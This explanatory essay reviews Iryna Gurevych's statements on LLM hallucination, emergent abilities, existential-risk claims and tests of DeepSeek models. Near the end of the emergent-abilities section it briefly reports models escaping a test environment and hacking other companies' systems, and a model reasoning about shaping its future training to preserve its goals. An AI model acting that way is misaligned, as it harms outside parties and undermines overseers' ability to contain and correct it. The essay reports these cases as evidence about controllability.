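# Iryna Gurevych's public statements on the risks and trustworthiness of large language models since 2023

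## Who Gurevych is, and how she explained ChatGPT's errors in 2023

Iryna Gurevych is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany. She works in natural language processing, which deals with getting computers to handle human language. Academia Europaea's page on her, *Iryna Gurevych*, lists a 1998 diploma in English and German linguistics from Vinnytsia in Ukraine and a 2003 doctorate in computational linguistics from the University of Duisburg-Essen. She has held her Darmstadt chair since 2009 and heads the university's Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab. She also has posts in Abu Dhabi and Sofia. She is a past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's leading professional society, and won the Royal Society's Milner Award for 2025, according to *Iryna Gurevych*, a short biography from the Austrian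 university IT:U.

Gurevych's public statements since 2023 mostly concern large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chat interface to an LLM. The user types a prompt, and the model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process does not guarantee a true answer. Researchers call output that sounds plausible but is false a hallucination. Gurevych also used that word in 2023, but in 2024 she spoke of confabulation.

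### The surgeon riddle and parametric knowledge

Gurevych explained these errors in an interview with Michaela Hütig for *Was kann KI?* ("What can AI do?"), the July 2023 issue of TU Darmstadt's newspaper, hoch³. Hütig asked why language models invent facts and explanations, and Gurevych gave two causes.

She called one of them "parametric knowledge bias". A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts (ChatGPT has 175 billion, according to the newspaper), and its parametric knowledge is what it has absorbed from its training text and stored in them. Information in the prompt can conflict with this knowledge. For example, someone might paste in a notice that a shop now closes at six, ask when it closes, and get the answer "eight" because most of the older web pages listed eight. Gurevych said the model tends to favour its parametric knowledge, and that the wording of the prompt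 can trigger or strengthen this effect. She added that people can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. If the stored material is false or irrelevant to the request, the result is a hallucination.

When Hütig asked for evidence, Gurevych described an experiment in which her lab gave ChatGPT a version of a puzzle well known in the English-speaking world. A boy named John and his father Bob are in an accident. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate on John because John is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is John's mother, and the puzzle is meant to make people notice their assumptions about gender. Gurevych reported that ChatGPT kept answering that the doctor had to be John's father, even when the researchers had told it that John had both a mother and a father.

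Without the added sentence, "the father" is a defensible answer, since John could have two fathers. Once the prompt says he has a mother and a father, and Bob is the father and a patient himself, only the mother is left. A model that still answers "the father" has failed to use information the user gave it.

The example still fits the cause a little awkwardly, because the riddle and its solution are both famous. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a study that compared language models with people on riddles, included it in the usual form, in which the father dies and the surgeon cries out that the boy is "my son". A model reproducing the riddle from its training text would have answered "his mother". ChatGPT instead assumed that the surgeon was a man, which is the assumption the riddle is meant to expose. So a general association between surgeons and men, learned from a vast number of texts, presumably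 outweighed the prompt, rather than a memory of this riddle. Both count as parametric knowledge in Gurevych's sense, but an editor could find and delete a single text more easily than an association spread across so many.

A later experiment produced the reverse error. In July 2025, SciTechDaily reported that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, New York, had given several commercial models altered versions of familiar puzzles and well-known medical ethics cases. They changed the surgeon riddle so that the text identified the father as the surgeon, but some of the models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. These models did give the stock solution despite the prompt, so this is a clearer example of what Gurevych described than the one she gave, and it involves models two years newer.

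Gurevych said her examples were isolated and that her group had built them for a limited number of scenarios, but that they indicated an influence of parametric knowledge that one cannot neglect. She also said that other trials had turned up prejudices in ChatGPT about physical laws and social norms, but described none of them. The interview does not include the prompts, the number of attempts, or the version of ChatGPT her group used.

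More systematic work supports her claim but also narrows it. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) tests comprehension with passages about invented people and things, about which no model could have stored knowledge. With real subjects, a right answer may come from stored knowledge that agrees with the text, and a wrong one from stored knowledge that conflicts with it. Models did well on plain statements and plain negations but much worse on hypothetical statements. Given "If John was tall, he would have been a basketball player" and asked who is tall, a model should answer that the text doesn't say. When the researchers brought real-world knowledge back in, conflicts with it barely affected some models on simple sentences, but those models fell back on stored knowledge when the sentences were hypothetical. So a model can misread a prompt even without competing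 knowledge, and relying on stored knowledge seems to do the most harm where the text is already hard to follow.

### Exposure bias

The other cause Gurevych gave lies in decoding, the procedure by which a model turns its predictions into text. The printed German is unclear here. It describes a model in live use as continuing from tokens it produced "during training", which is not how such models work. She almost certainly meant what researchers call exposure bias, which is usually explained as follows.

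During training, the model gets the beginning of a real text and predicts the next token. It then gets the true token, whatever it predicted, before predicting the one after. Training raises the probability P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and all the earlier tokens y come from the real text (the "ground truth", in Gurevych's words). When the model is in use, it has produced all of those earlier tokens itself. Suppose it has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney. In training, the real text would have supplied "Canberra" before the next prediction. In use, the model has to continue from "Sydney", and the most likely continuation is more text that treats Sydney as the capital, perhaps a description of its parliament building.

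Gurevych said that the mismatch does more harm the longer the output runs. Part of the reason is that a longer output has more chances for an error. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of starting an error, independently of the rest, an answer of 100 tokens would be free of errors about 90% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time. Exposure bias makes this worse, because one error makes the next more likely. Real models are more complicated than this calculation assumes, and they can also correct their own mistakes.

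She also mentioned randomness. Whoever runs a model can let it sometimes pick less likely tokens instead of always the most likely one, which makes the text livelier but, she said, also leads to more errors of fact and consistency. The usual control is a number called temperature. If there are two possible next tokens, a right one with a probability of 90% and a wrong one with 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these probabilities to 75% and 25%.

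Exposure bias probably helps to explain why ChatGPT's long answers drift, but it does much less to explain why short ones are false. A model asked for the year of someone's birth can get the first token of its answer wrong, before there is any earlier output to cause the error. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training favours the ones that score well, so its training had included continuing from its own output.

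In the same issue, her colleague Andreas Kaminski, who teaches the philosophy of science and technology at TU Darmstadt, gave a more fundamental explanation, that nothing in the model's basic training was aimed at truth. He had asked ChatGPT about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and got false results. The model, he said, had learned to form sentences in a style like Wittgenstein's, and "a measure of similarity is not a criterion of truth". In his view, the later rounds of reinforcement learning had not taught it to tell true statements from ones that merely sound similar. If he is right, removing the two causes Gurevych described would not be enough, because a model that followed every prompt and was never thrown off by its own output would still make things up.

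Neither of them said how often ChatGPT makes errors. The page after Gurevych's interview says that one in five answers is wrong on average, but that figure comes from Ruth Stock-Homburg, a professor of business administration whose team had given ChatGPT thousands of queries over several weeks.

### Cleaner data, retrieval and sturdier models

Asked what could be done, Gurevych began with the training data. She said developers mainly used CommonCrawl, an uncurated collection of more than two billion web pages that includes established sites as well as unreliable news pages and racist sources. Because a model's output partly reflects its training data, she wanted false statements filtered out as early as possible.

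She thought the collection was too large for anyone to clean completely, even by automatic means. At one minute per page, two billion pages would take about 33 million hours to read, or close to 20,000 working years. Two billion is a low figure, nearer to a single crawl of the web than to the whole archive. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) described Common Crawl as a small nonprofit whose freely available archive goes back to 2008 and holds more than 9.5 petabytes.

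Gurevych instead proposed that those who compile the data could leave out obvious sources of unwanted content in future versions and check the rest by sampling. She thought this would mean redesigning the collection process, for instance by splitting it into smaller, more manageable components. A developer can estimate how bad a component is from a sample, without reading it all. If 1% of its pages are bad, a random draw of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample won't reveal all the bad pages, but the developer can use it to decide which component to drop or rework, which is presumably why she wanted smaller ones.

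Developers were somewhat less passive than her description suggests. OpenAI had already filtered Common Crawl automatically for GPT-3, the 2020 model she mentions in the interview, and many of the best-known public training sets are filtered extracts of the same archive. But the dependence she described has lasted. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, finds that the web datasets that dominate training derive "almost exclusively from Common Crawl". *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describes an approach similar to her idea of smaller, separately managed parts, with one software pipeline for curated data and another for web data. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), which published Baack's report, went further than Gurevych had. It called for dedicated intermediaries to filter Common Crawl openly and keep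 the filters up to date, and for less reliance on such sources in the long term.

At any scale, automatic filters are much worse at recognising well-written falsehoods than spam, gibberish or blacklisted sites. Even perfect filtering would not have helped with John and Bob, because the association between surgeons and men can come from many accurate pages alone.

Her next remedy was retrieval, which gives the model a search component so that it can look things up in a reliable, current source while it answers. Developers would train the model to use that source as well as its "possibly contaminated" parametric knowledge. She said research had shown that models with retrieval hallucinate less than models without it, but she named no study. Chat assistants now routinely search the web before they answer.

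This remedy is in some tension with her own diagnosis. Retrieved text reaches the model as part of the input, just as the user's words do, and a model that overrides the prompt may override the retrieved page too. The training she mentions is therefore essential to the proposal. But training a model to rely on whatever it retrieves creates the opposite risk. If it retrieves a page with a false claim about a medical treatment, it may replace a correct answer with the false one. Gurevych asked for a *reliable* source, but a search of the open web returns pages from much the same mixture that she wanted to screen out of the training data.

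Gurevych saw retrieval as only one of several algorithmic options. Since nobody can filter out everything harmful, she considered it most important to make the models themselves more robust against distortions and harmful content in their training data, though she did not explain how. She closed by urging researchers to handle training data with great care and to remember the responsibility they take on when they train a large model on real data from the internet.

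### The headline, and the Sonntagszeitung article

The interview ran under a much blunter headline in quotation marks, "Momentan eher Risiko als echter Nutzen" ("Currently more risk than real benefit"). None of Gurevych's printed answers contains this sentence. She does not weigh risks against benefits anywhere in the printed text, and Hütig did not ask her to. The sentence may well come from a longer version that the newspaper announced online. The notice that TU Darmstadt (2023) posted on 7 July mentions a forecast of how the technology might change the world, which the printed text lacks. But the printed interview alone does not support attributing the sentence to her. Her lab repeated it only as the headline when announcing the interview, and titled the announcement with something she did say: *We should encourage the most careful and responsible use of data* (TU Darmstadt, 2023).

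Similar caution applies to "Traue keiner KI!", an article published on 5 May 2024 in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung, a national Sunday newspaper. The lab's notice, TU Darmstadt's *Don't trust any AI!* (2024), describes it as an article on the dangers of hallucinations with insights from Gurevych on how to guard against them, but quotes none of her advice. The command in the title also goes well beyond anything in the hoch³ interview, where she wanted to repair the models and never told readers to distrust all of them.

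Three months later, in TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024), a press release on a study of what language models can learn, she advised users to tell a system explicitly what to do and, if possible, give it examples. This puts more of the necessary information into the prompt. It helps to the extent that the model follows the prompt, which she had found inadequate in 2023.

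### Her forecast, and the rates of 2026

In the same press release, Gurevych said that the tendency of models to produce plausible but false results "is likely to persist", even though the models had improved dramatically.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, based on a test of factual knowledge named AA-Omniscience. The rates for leading models vary widely. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

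The firm calculates these rates only from the questions that a model does not answer correctly, which are those it answers wrongly or declines, for instance by admitting that it does not know. The rate is the share of those questions that it answers wrongly. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, answers five wrongly and declines five has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 30 right, answers seven wrongly and declines 63 has a rate of only 10%, even though it gives more false answers. A model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. The rate measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, so a user who wants to know how often an answer will be false also needs the number of correct answers.

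On this evidence Gurevych was right. Some of the strongest models still make up an answer to at least half of the questions they cannot answer correctly. General ability does not seem to determine this rate. By the firm's own ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon was the best model available in late October, with a rate of 11%, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November, with 59%. The rate probably depends largely on whether developers reward a model for admitting ignorance. If a scoring rule gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", guessing is always the better policy, and a model trained under this rule will guess. Gurevych did not include this incentive in her 2023 explanation, and it may be easier to change than either of the causes she gave.

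The test also covers only part of her subject. It measures recall of facts that a model may or may not have absorbed, while the surgeon riddle included the decisive fact in the prompt. A model could score 4% on this test and still give the wrong answer about John's mother. Her forecast was also easy to meet because she gave no rate or date. Only a rate close to zero across the leading models would have counted clearly against it, and so far only Gemini 4 Argon comes near that.

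## The 2024 study of emergent abilities and her statement on existential threat

The press release in which Gurevych made this forecast was mainly about whether language models acquire abilities that nobody trained them to have. It announced *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a study by Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva, Rachneet Sachdeva, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych. The group presented the study in August 2024 at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. Several news outlets reported that it had shown AI to be no threat to humanity's existence, a broader claim than Gurevych made in her own comments.

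### Why emergent abilities caused alarm

A language model's average error in predicting the next token usually falls smoothly as developers add parameters and training text, so they can estimate a larger model's error before training it. Its performance on a particular task may improve less smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

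The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They said it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models, because performance stays close to chance until models reach a certain size and then rises well above chance. Their paper lists 137 such abilities.

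If addition can appear this way, so might deception or the planning of an attack. A developer who found a small model harmless in tests would learn little about the next one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who led the 2024 study with Gurevych, said the fear was that larger models "might acquire hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning".

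He later linked this fear to the calls for a six-month pause in AI development and to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Frontier AI*, a government discussion paper for that summit, included some of his work. The press office at TU Darmstadt went further and described AI laws around the world as a response to emergent abilities. That can't be quite right for the European Union, because the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before Wei and colleagues published their definition.

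In October 2023, the German public broadcaster Hessischer Rundfunk showed a documentary called "Übernehmen jetzt die Maschinen?!". Its makers interviewed Gurevych and other Darmstadt experts, according to TU Darmstadt's *Are the machines taking over now?* (2023), a notice that does not report what she said.

Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that they come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. If a model has to produce four digits and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from about 6% to 66%, which looks like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, they found smooth improvement.

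Berti and colleagues are not convinced, noting that partial credit treats 2724 as nearly right when the correct sum is 9724, although it is off by 7,000. They add that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, show jumps even under graded scoring. The dispute over how sudden the improvement is remains open. Lu and colleagues instead asked where the ability comes from.

### What Lu and colleagues tested

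A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. People can get it to do a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Given "cold: hot, up: down, early:", a large base model will probably continue with "late". This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers call a prompt with examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot".

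Instruction tuning changes a base model's parameters by training it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. The tuned model can then usually respond to "Give the opposite of 'early'" without any examples. The models behind chat assistants have all been trained this way.

Few-shot prompting and instruction tuning both make it harder to tell whether an ability is emergent. Much of the earlier evidence came from few-shot prompts, so a high score might reflect a general ability to continue a pattern. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained on many tasks, possibly including some similar to the test. Lu and colleagues therefore needed to test models without either technique. If a large base model beat chance on a question given without examples and smaller ones did not, the ability would count as emergent in the strict sense. If the large model succeeded only when given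 examples, the group would attribute the success to in-context learning.

The researchers tested 20 models on 22 tasks in two settings, according to the Tom's Guide article *Don’t worry AI won’t kill off humanity*. The models included GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with roughly 30 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues name four families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's T5, Meta's LLaMA, and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In some tasks, a model had to keep track of objects as people swapped them, or make logical deductions. One physics question was whether a bug or a car accelerates more when the bug hits the windshield. (The bug does, because the same force acts on a much smaller mass.) The scoring was fairly lenient, and correct answers counted even if they did not match the expected wording.

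Tom's Guide puts the number of experiments at 1,000, while the University of Bath's press release puts it in the "thousands". Twenty models, 22 tasks and two settings make 880 combinations, so 1,000 looks closer.

Berti and colleagues report that, without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, a quiz on Hindu mythology, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which asks about the grammatical roles of invented words. Lu and colleagues did not count either as reasoning, since the first depends on memory and the second on familiarity with the form of language. They concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge together explain what people had taken for emergent abilities. "Memory" here means knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Tom's Guide mistakenly explained it as a chatbot's recollection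 of earlier conversations with the user.

Instruction-tuned models, the ones people actually use, do answer questions without examples. The group proposed that they draw on the same capacity as in-context learning, with the instruction taking the place of the examples. Results from base models alone could not establish this. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested it more directly. They instruction-tuned base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, producing 90 tuned models. Then they compared how well a base model did with examples and how well its tuned version did without them.

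The base and tuned models' scores correlated significantly across tasks. Both kinds of model also did worse when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic, or replaced informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1". The correlation is fairly weak evidence, because a pupil and a professor may also find the same questions hard. Stronger evidence is that, on tasks unlike those used for tuning, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve from examples. But the largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have seen some of the test tasks in their original training.

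Tom's Guide reported that the 2024 study did not cover dangers from misuse and did not rule out that future AI systems could pose an existential threat.

### What Gurevych said

TU Darmstadt published the fullest version of her comments on 12 August 2024. She began by saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". This is consistent with the paper's limits and contradicts how some headlines later interpreted the results.

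She then said that there was no evidence for the "purported emergence of complex thinking skills" that people had linked to particular threats. This is a fair summary of the experiments. It describes the existing evidence and makes no prediction about models that nobody had yet tested. She did not name the threats, but the press office's text around her quotation mentions models that become independent and escape human control, and she probably meant something like that.

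Gurevych then made the much bolder claim that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all." The experiments hardly test this, because Lu and colleagues compared existing models' answers under different conditions and did not try to steer what a model learned. Gurevych may have meant that people largely determine a model's skills through the tasks they choose for instruction tuning and the examples they put in prompts. The 2025 follow-up offers some support for that, since tuned models tended to do best on tasks close to those in their tuning data. But adding a skill on purpose is different from preventing a model from learning an unwanted one, which is what people were worried about.

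She concluded that future research should "therefore" focus on other risks, such as the use of these models to generate fake news. A lack of evidence is not enough to justify that judgement about priorities. A possible harm can deserve study because it would be very large, and without research nobody would find any evidence of it.

None of these comments includes the word "existential". Gurevych came closest to the subject five months later in the follow-up paper, which she co-authored and whose conclusion describes concerns about an existential threat from LLMs as "overstated". That is milder than denying the threat, since people can exaggerate a real danger.

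Her advice that users give explicit instructions and examples follows more directly from the results, because examples raised the scores. The wording may not have been hers, since the release from Bath attributes almost the same advice to Tayyar Madabushi, including the remark that relying on a model for complex tasks without such help is likely to be a mistake.

### The Bath release and the headlines

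The University of Bath (2024) announced the study in much stronger terms. It opened its press release by saying that LLMs cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and therefore "pose no existential threat to humanity". It called them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said that developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", although people could still misuse them. The press office wrote these sentences, which are not quotations from the researchers. They also go well beyond the paper, which did not measure safety. A model that reliably follows instructions will also follow harmful ones unless its developers prevent it.

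Tayyar Madabushi also made a stronger claim than Gurevych, who had spoken of missing evidence. He treated the matter as settled, saying the study showed that the fear of a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous" was "not valid". Unlike her, he concluded that it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats". He also complained that talk of such threats held back the adoption of the technology.

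In the Darmstadt version, Gurevych's statement begins with "However", which marks it as a qualification of the findings. The Bath release replaced that word with an ellipsis and put the statement at the very end, so it reads more like an afterthought.

Journalists mostly followed Bath's account. Tom's Guide ran a headline telling readers not to worry because AI would not kill off humanity, though the article reported the authors' caveats. New Atlas asked whether AI poses an existential threat and reported that, according to the researchers, "the answer is no". It also presented "controllable, predictable and safe" as the researchers' own words. In *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?*, GZERO Media told readers that the models could not grow smart enough to kill everyone. DailyAI ran a milder headline, *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an ‘existential threat’* (2024), and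 said in its summary that other risks remained.

Some of this coverage also generalized from language models to AI as a whole, which neither researcher had done. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a University of Bath blog post, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) wrote that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential threat, but he saw no indication that this was likely or even possible.

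### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if Lu and colleagues are right about where the abilities come from, the abilities are still there. With examples in the prompt, large models could do things that small ones could not, and accuracy at three-digit addition still went from 8% to 80%. In-context learning explains the jump better, but a developer who had tested only the smaller model would have been just as surprised. In-context learning also depends on scale, since Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that a base model must be "sufficiently large" to generalise from examples. So the worry about abilities appearing without warning partly remains, as a worry about which tasks the next model will be able to learn from a prompt. Developers still have that worry. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability"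 as a reason why it is hard to make rigorous safety arguments for AI.

The distinction may not matter for a harmful ability. If a model can help to plan a cyberattack only after someone has shown it two examples, an attacker will supply them. Models can be misused without emergent abilities, as Gurevych and Tayyar Madabushi both recognised when they pointed to fake news.

The meaning of the low scores without examples is also uncertain. A base model given a bare question may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, because nothing in the prompt shows that it should answer. The examples may then reveal an ability the model already had. Tayyar Madabushi distinguishes following instructions from an inherent ability to solve problems, but both views predict that a model will fail without examples and succeed with them.

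Tasks that break familiar rules can help decide between the two accounts. In base 9, for example, 27 + 15 is 43, while in decimal it is 42. Someone who understands carrying can adapt to the new base, but a model that relies on patterns in its training text will tend to give the decimal answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite research in which instruction-tuned models struggled with such tasks, which favours their account, at least for the models of the time.

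The study also provides little evidence about the most advanced commercial models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well over a year before the Bangkok conference, but it does not belong to any of the four model families that Berti and colleagues name. Leaving out such models is understandable, since the comparison needs both a base model and a tuned version, and companies often provide only the tuned one. Berti and colleagues think that the results of later models, such as OpenAI's o3, call the relevance of the study's findings into question.

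High scores from newer models don't refute the paper, because Lu and colleagues were trying to separate out the effects of additional training, and those models have had a great deal of it. The scores do weaken the conclusion about threats, since whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do after all of its training, whichever stage the ability came from.

The best reply on the authors' behalf is that abilities that depend on instructions are more predictable than abilities that appear by themselves. Tayyar Madabushi argues that a system that needs clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks lacks autonomy, so it will not start a dangerous project on its own. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a fuller version of the underlying theory, in which a model extrapolates from patterns in its training data and the prompt selects which patterns it uses. If this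 is correct, developers can learn a lot about what a model might do by studying its training data and testing prompts, and they have less reason to expect an ability with no basis in either.

This is a serious argument against one kind of disaster, in which a model spontaneously forms a plan. It is weaker when someone gives a model a goal and lets it choose the means, because the instruction then no longer determines what the model does. Web text also contains many examples of deception and strategic planning. The training data of leading models is mostly secret, so outsiders can rarely make the predictions that should be possible under the theory.

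Evidence from 2026 counts against Gurevych's claim that people can control the learning process "very well". In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had halted some training after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies' systems. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for containing and monitoring models from training onwards. Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to keep training from changing them.

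## Her 2025 articles on DeepSeek and the state of AI

Lu and colleagues had tested base models and instruction-tuned ones. In September 2024, a month after they presented their study, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1-Zero and R1, whose parameters anyone could download. Gurevych wrote two newspaper articles about these developments in 2025 with Irina Bigoulaeva, a researcher in her lab who had also worked on the 2024 study.

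### How developers train reasoning models

An ordinary chat model usually starts its answer immediately. Asked for 17 × 24, it may have to produce the first digit of the result before it has written any intermediate steps. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two, because each new token can draw on all the text so far. Users had prompted models to write out such steps for years. Reasoning models do it without being asked, often at great length, because their training rewards it.

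Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, describes in his newsletter Ahead of AI how DeepSeek made its models. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out the steps in the required form. It writes several attempts at each problem, and training compares their scores. If one attempt in four is right, training makes the tokens in that attempt more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from the problem.

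This method doesn't require anyone to write out solutions, but it does require problems whose answers a program can check, so it suits mathematics and programming especially well. To make R1, DeepSeek added more reinforcement learning and several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples.

### The test in hoch³

In a guest article for the May 2025 issue of hoch³, Gurevych and Bigoulaeva wrote that R1 and R1-Zero far surpassed other models in reasoning. That was true compared with ordinary chat models, but DeepSeek reported only that R1 did about as well as o1. The two researchers wanted to know how well the models reasoned about short, simple English texts.

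They tested four "distilled" models, smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek released alongside R1. Each text contained a particular grammatical structure, such as the comparative correlative ("the more …, the more …"). For comparison, they used two Meta models, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-2 70B, each in its base form and after instruction tuning in the lab.

Their example starts from the sentence "The more often A happens, the more often B happens." In the version they called untypical, they asked, "How often does B happen if A happens rarely?" In the version they called typical, they presented the sentence as a "Premise" and "A happens rarely" as a "Hypothesis", and the model had to complete "Answer: B happens (often/rarely)". The expected answer is presumably "rarely" in both versions.

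The second layout comes from natural language inference, a standard task in which a system decides whether one statement follows from another. The example differs slightly from the usual format because its "hypothesis" is an extra fact, not the statement to be judged. Gurevych and Bigoulaeva say this layout is more common in the usual training datasets, where questions like the plain one are rare.

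All the models could solve the tasks in the premise-and-hypothesis layout. The DeepSeek and Llama models had difficulty with the untypical wording, and instruction tuning did not help the Llama models much. Gurevych and Bigoulaeva concluded that LLMs in general have trouble with tasks whose format does not resemble their training data, however hard or easy the task is. They wrote that DeepSeek seems to share this weakness despite its reputation for reasoning.

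The article gives no accuracy figures, so "difficulty" could mean a score of 80% or 30%. It also omits the number of questions and the names of the four DeepSeek models, and it cites no paper reporting the experiment.

Language models had struggled with the comparative correlative before. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Weissweiler and colleagues, who found that the models' internal states clearly distinguished sentences with this structure from similar ones without it. But when the models had to apply the meaning of such a sentence, none did better than chance. Solving the task in even one layout looks like progress by comparison, though the two tests differed.

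### Whether format explains the failures

The two wordings differ in format as well as familiarity. The premise-and-hypothesis version, as printed, offers two answers, so a model that guessed would be right half the time, while the plain question offers no options. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) identifies several ways in which ready-made options can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96% of the flawed outputs from Google's model Gemma combined faulty reasoning with a correct guess. Models sometimes gave the answer before the reasoning.

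The plain question is also harder than it looks. Strictly, the sentence about A and B means only that B becomes more frequent as A does. Suppose B happens 100 times a year, plus once more for every A. Then B is frequent even when A is rare. The safest answer would be "less often than if A happened a lot" or "the text doesn't give enough information". Most people would still answer "rarely", and a choice between "often" and "rarely" pushes a model towards the same answer. An open question leaves room for the more careful answer, which a reasoning model may be especially likely to give. Gurevych and Bigoulaeva did not describe their scoring, so it is unclear whether they would have marked that answer wrong.

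The researchers also had to make an assumption about what the models were trained on, since neither Meta nor DeepSeek has published its full training data. Plain questions are common on the web, so they presumably had in mind the curated datasets that developers use to tune and test models. An experiment with a model whose training text is public would be more convincing, because researchers could count how often each format occurs in that text and check whether accuracy rises with the count.

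The base Llama models are the weakest part of the evidence. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to testing the reasoning of base models because these models have learned to continue text, but researchers judge them by standards such as correctness. A line ending in "Answer: B happens" leaves a more obvious gap for a text predictor to fill than a bare question does. This objection doesn't apply to the instruction-tuned Llama models, so their failures count for more.

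Other work by the group makes the explanation more plausible. In the follow-up to the 2024 study, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had already seen scores fall when neutral labels replaced "Premise" and "Hypothesis". They also tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on four mixtures of tasks and tested each version on two inference tasks. The first mixture included the test task, the second included a related inference task, the third had a broad range of tasks but no inference, and the fourth had only text generation. The model tended to do better when the training tasks were closer to the test, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to having only two test tasks.

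In another experiment, they trained a model to write its own solved examples of a task before answering, then put those examples into the base model's prompt. From the resulting scores, they concluded that instruction tuning does carry over to new tasks.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Gurevych, Jingcheng Niu and three others also studied how in-context learning works. They described it as more than memorization but less than an independent algorithm. A model that merely recalled its training text should fail on anything new, while a change of layout should hardly affect one that had learned a general procedure for manipulating symbols. A model between the two could well handle new content but struggle with an unfamiliar layout.

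### Whether it was a test of R1

Gurevych and Bigoulaeva justified using the distilled models by writing that DeepSeek had trained them with the same procedure as R1 and R1-Zero, and that their abilities were therefore comparable. The premise is wrong. DeepSeek made the distilled models from existing Llama models and models in the Qwen family, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. It fine-tuned them to imitate, token by token, about 800,000 worked answers collected largely with the help of R1. DeepSeek's paper on R1 states that the company used no reinforcement learning at this stage, so the distilled models never went through the trial and error that produced R1's abilities.

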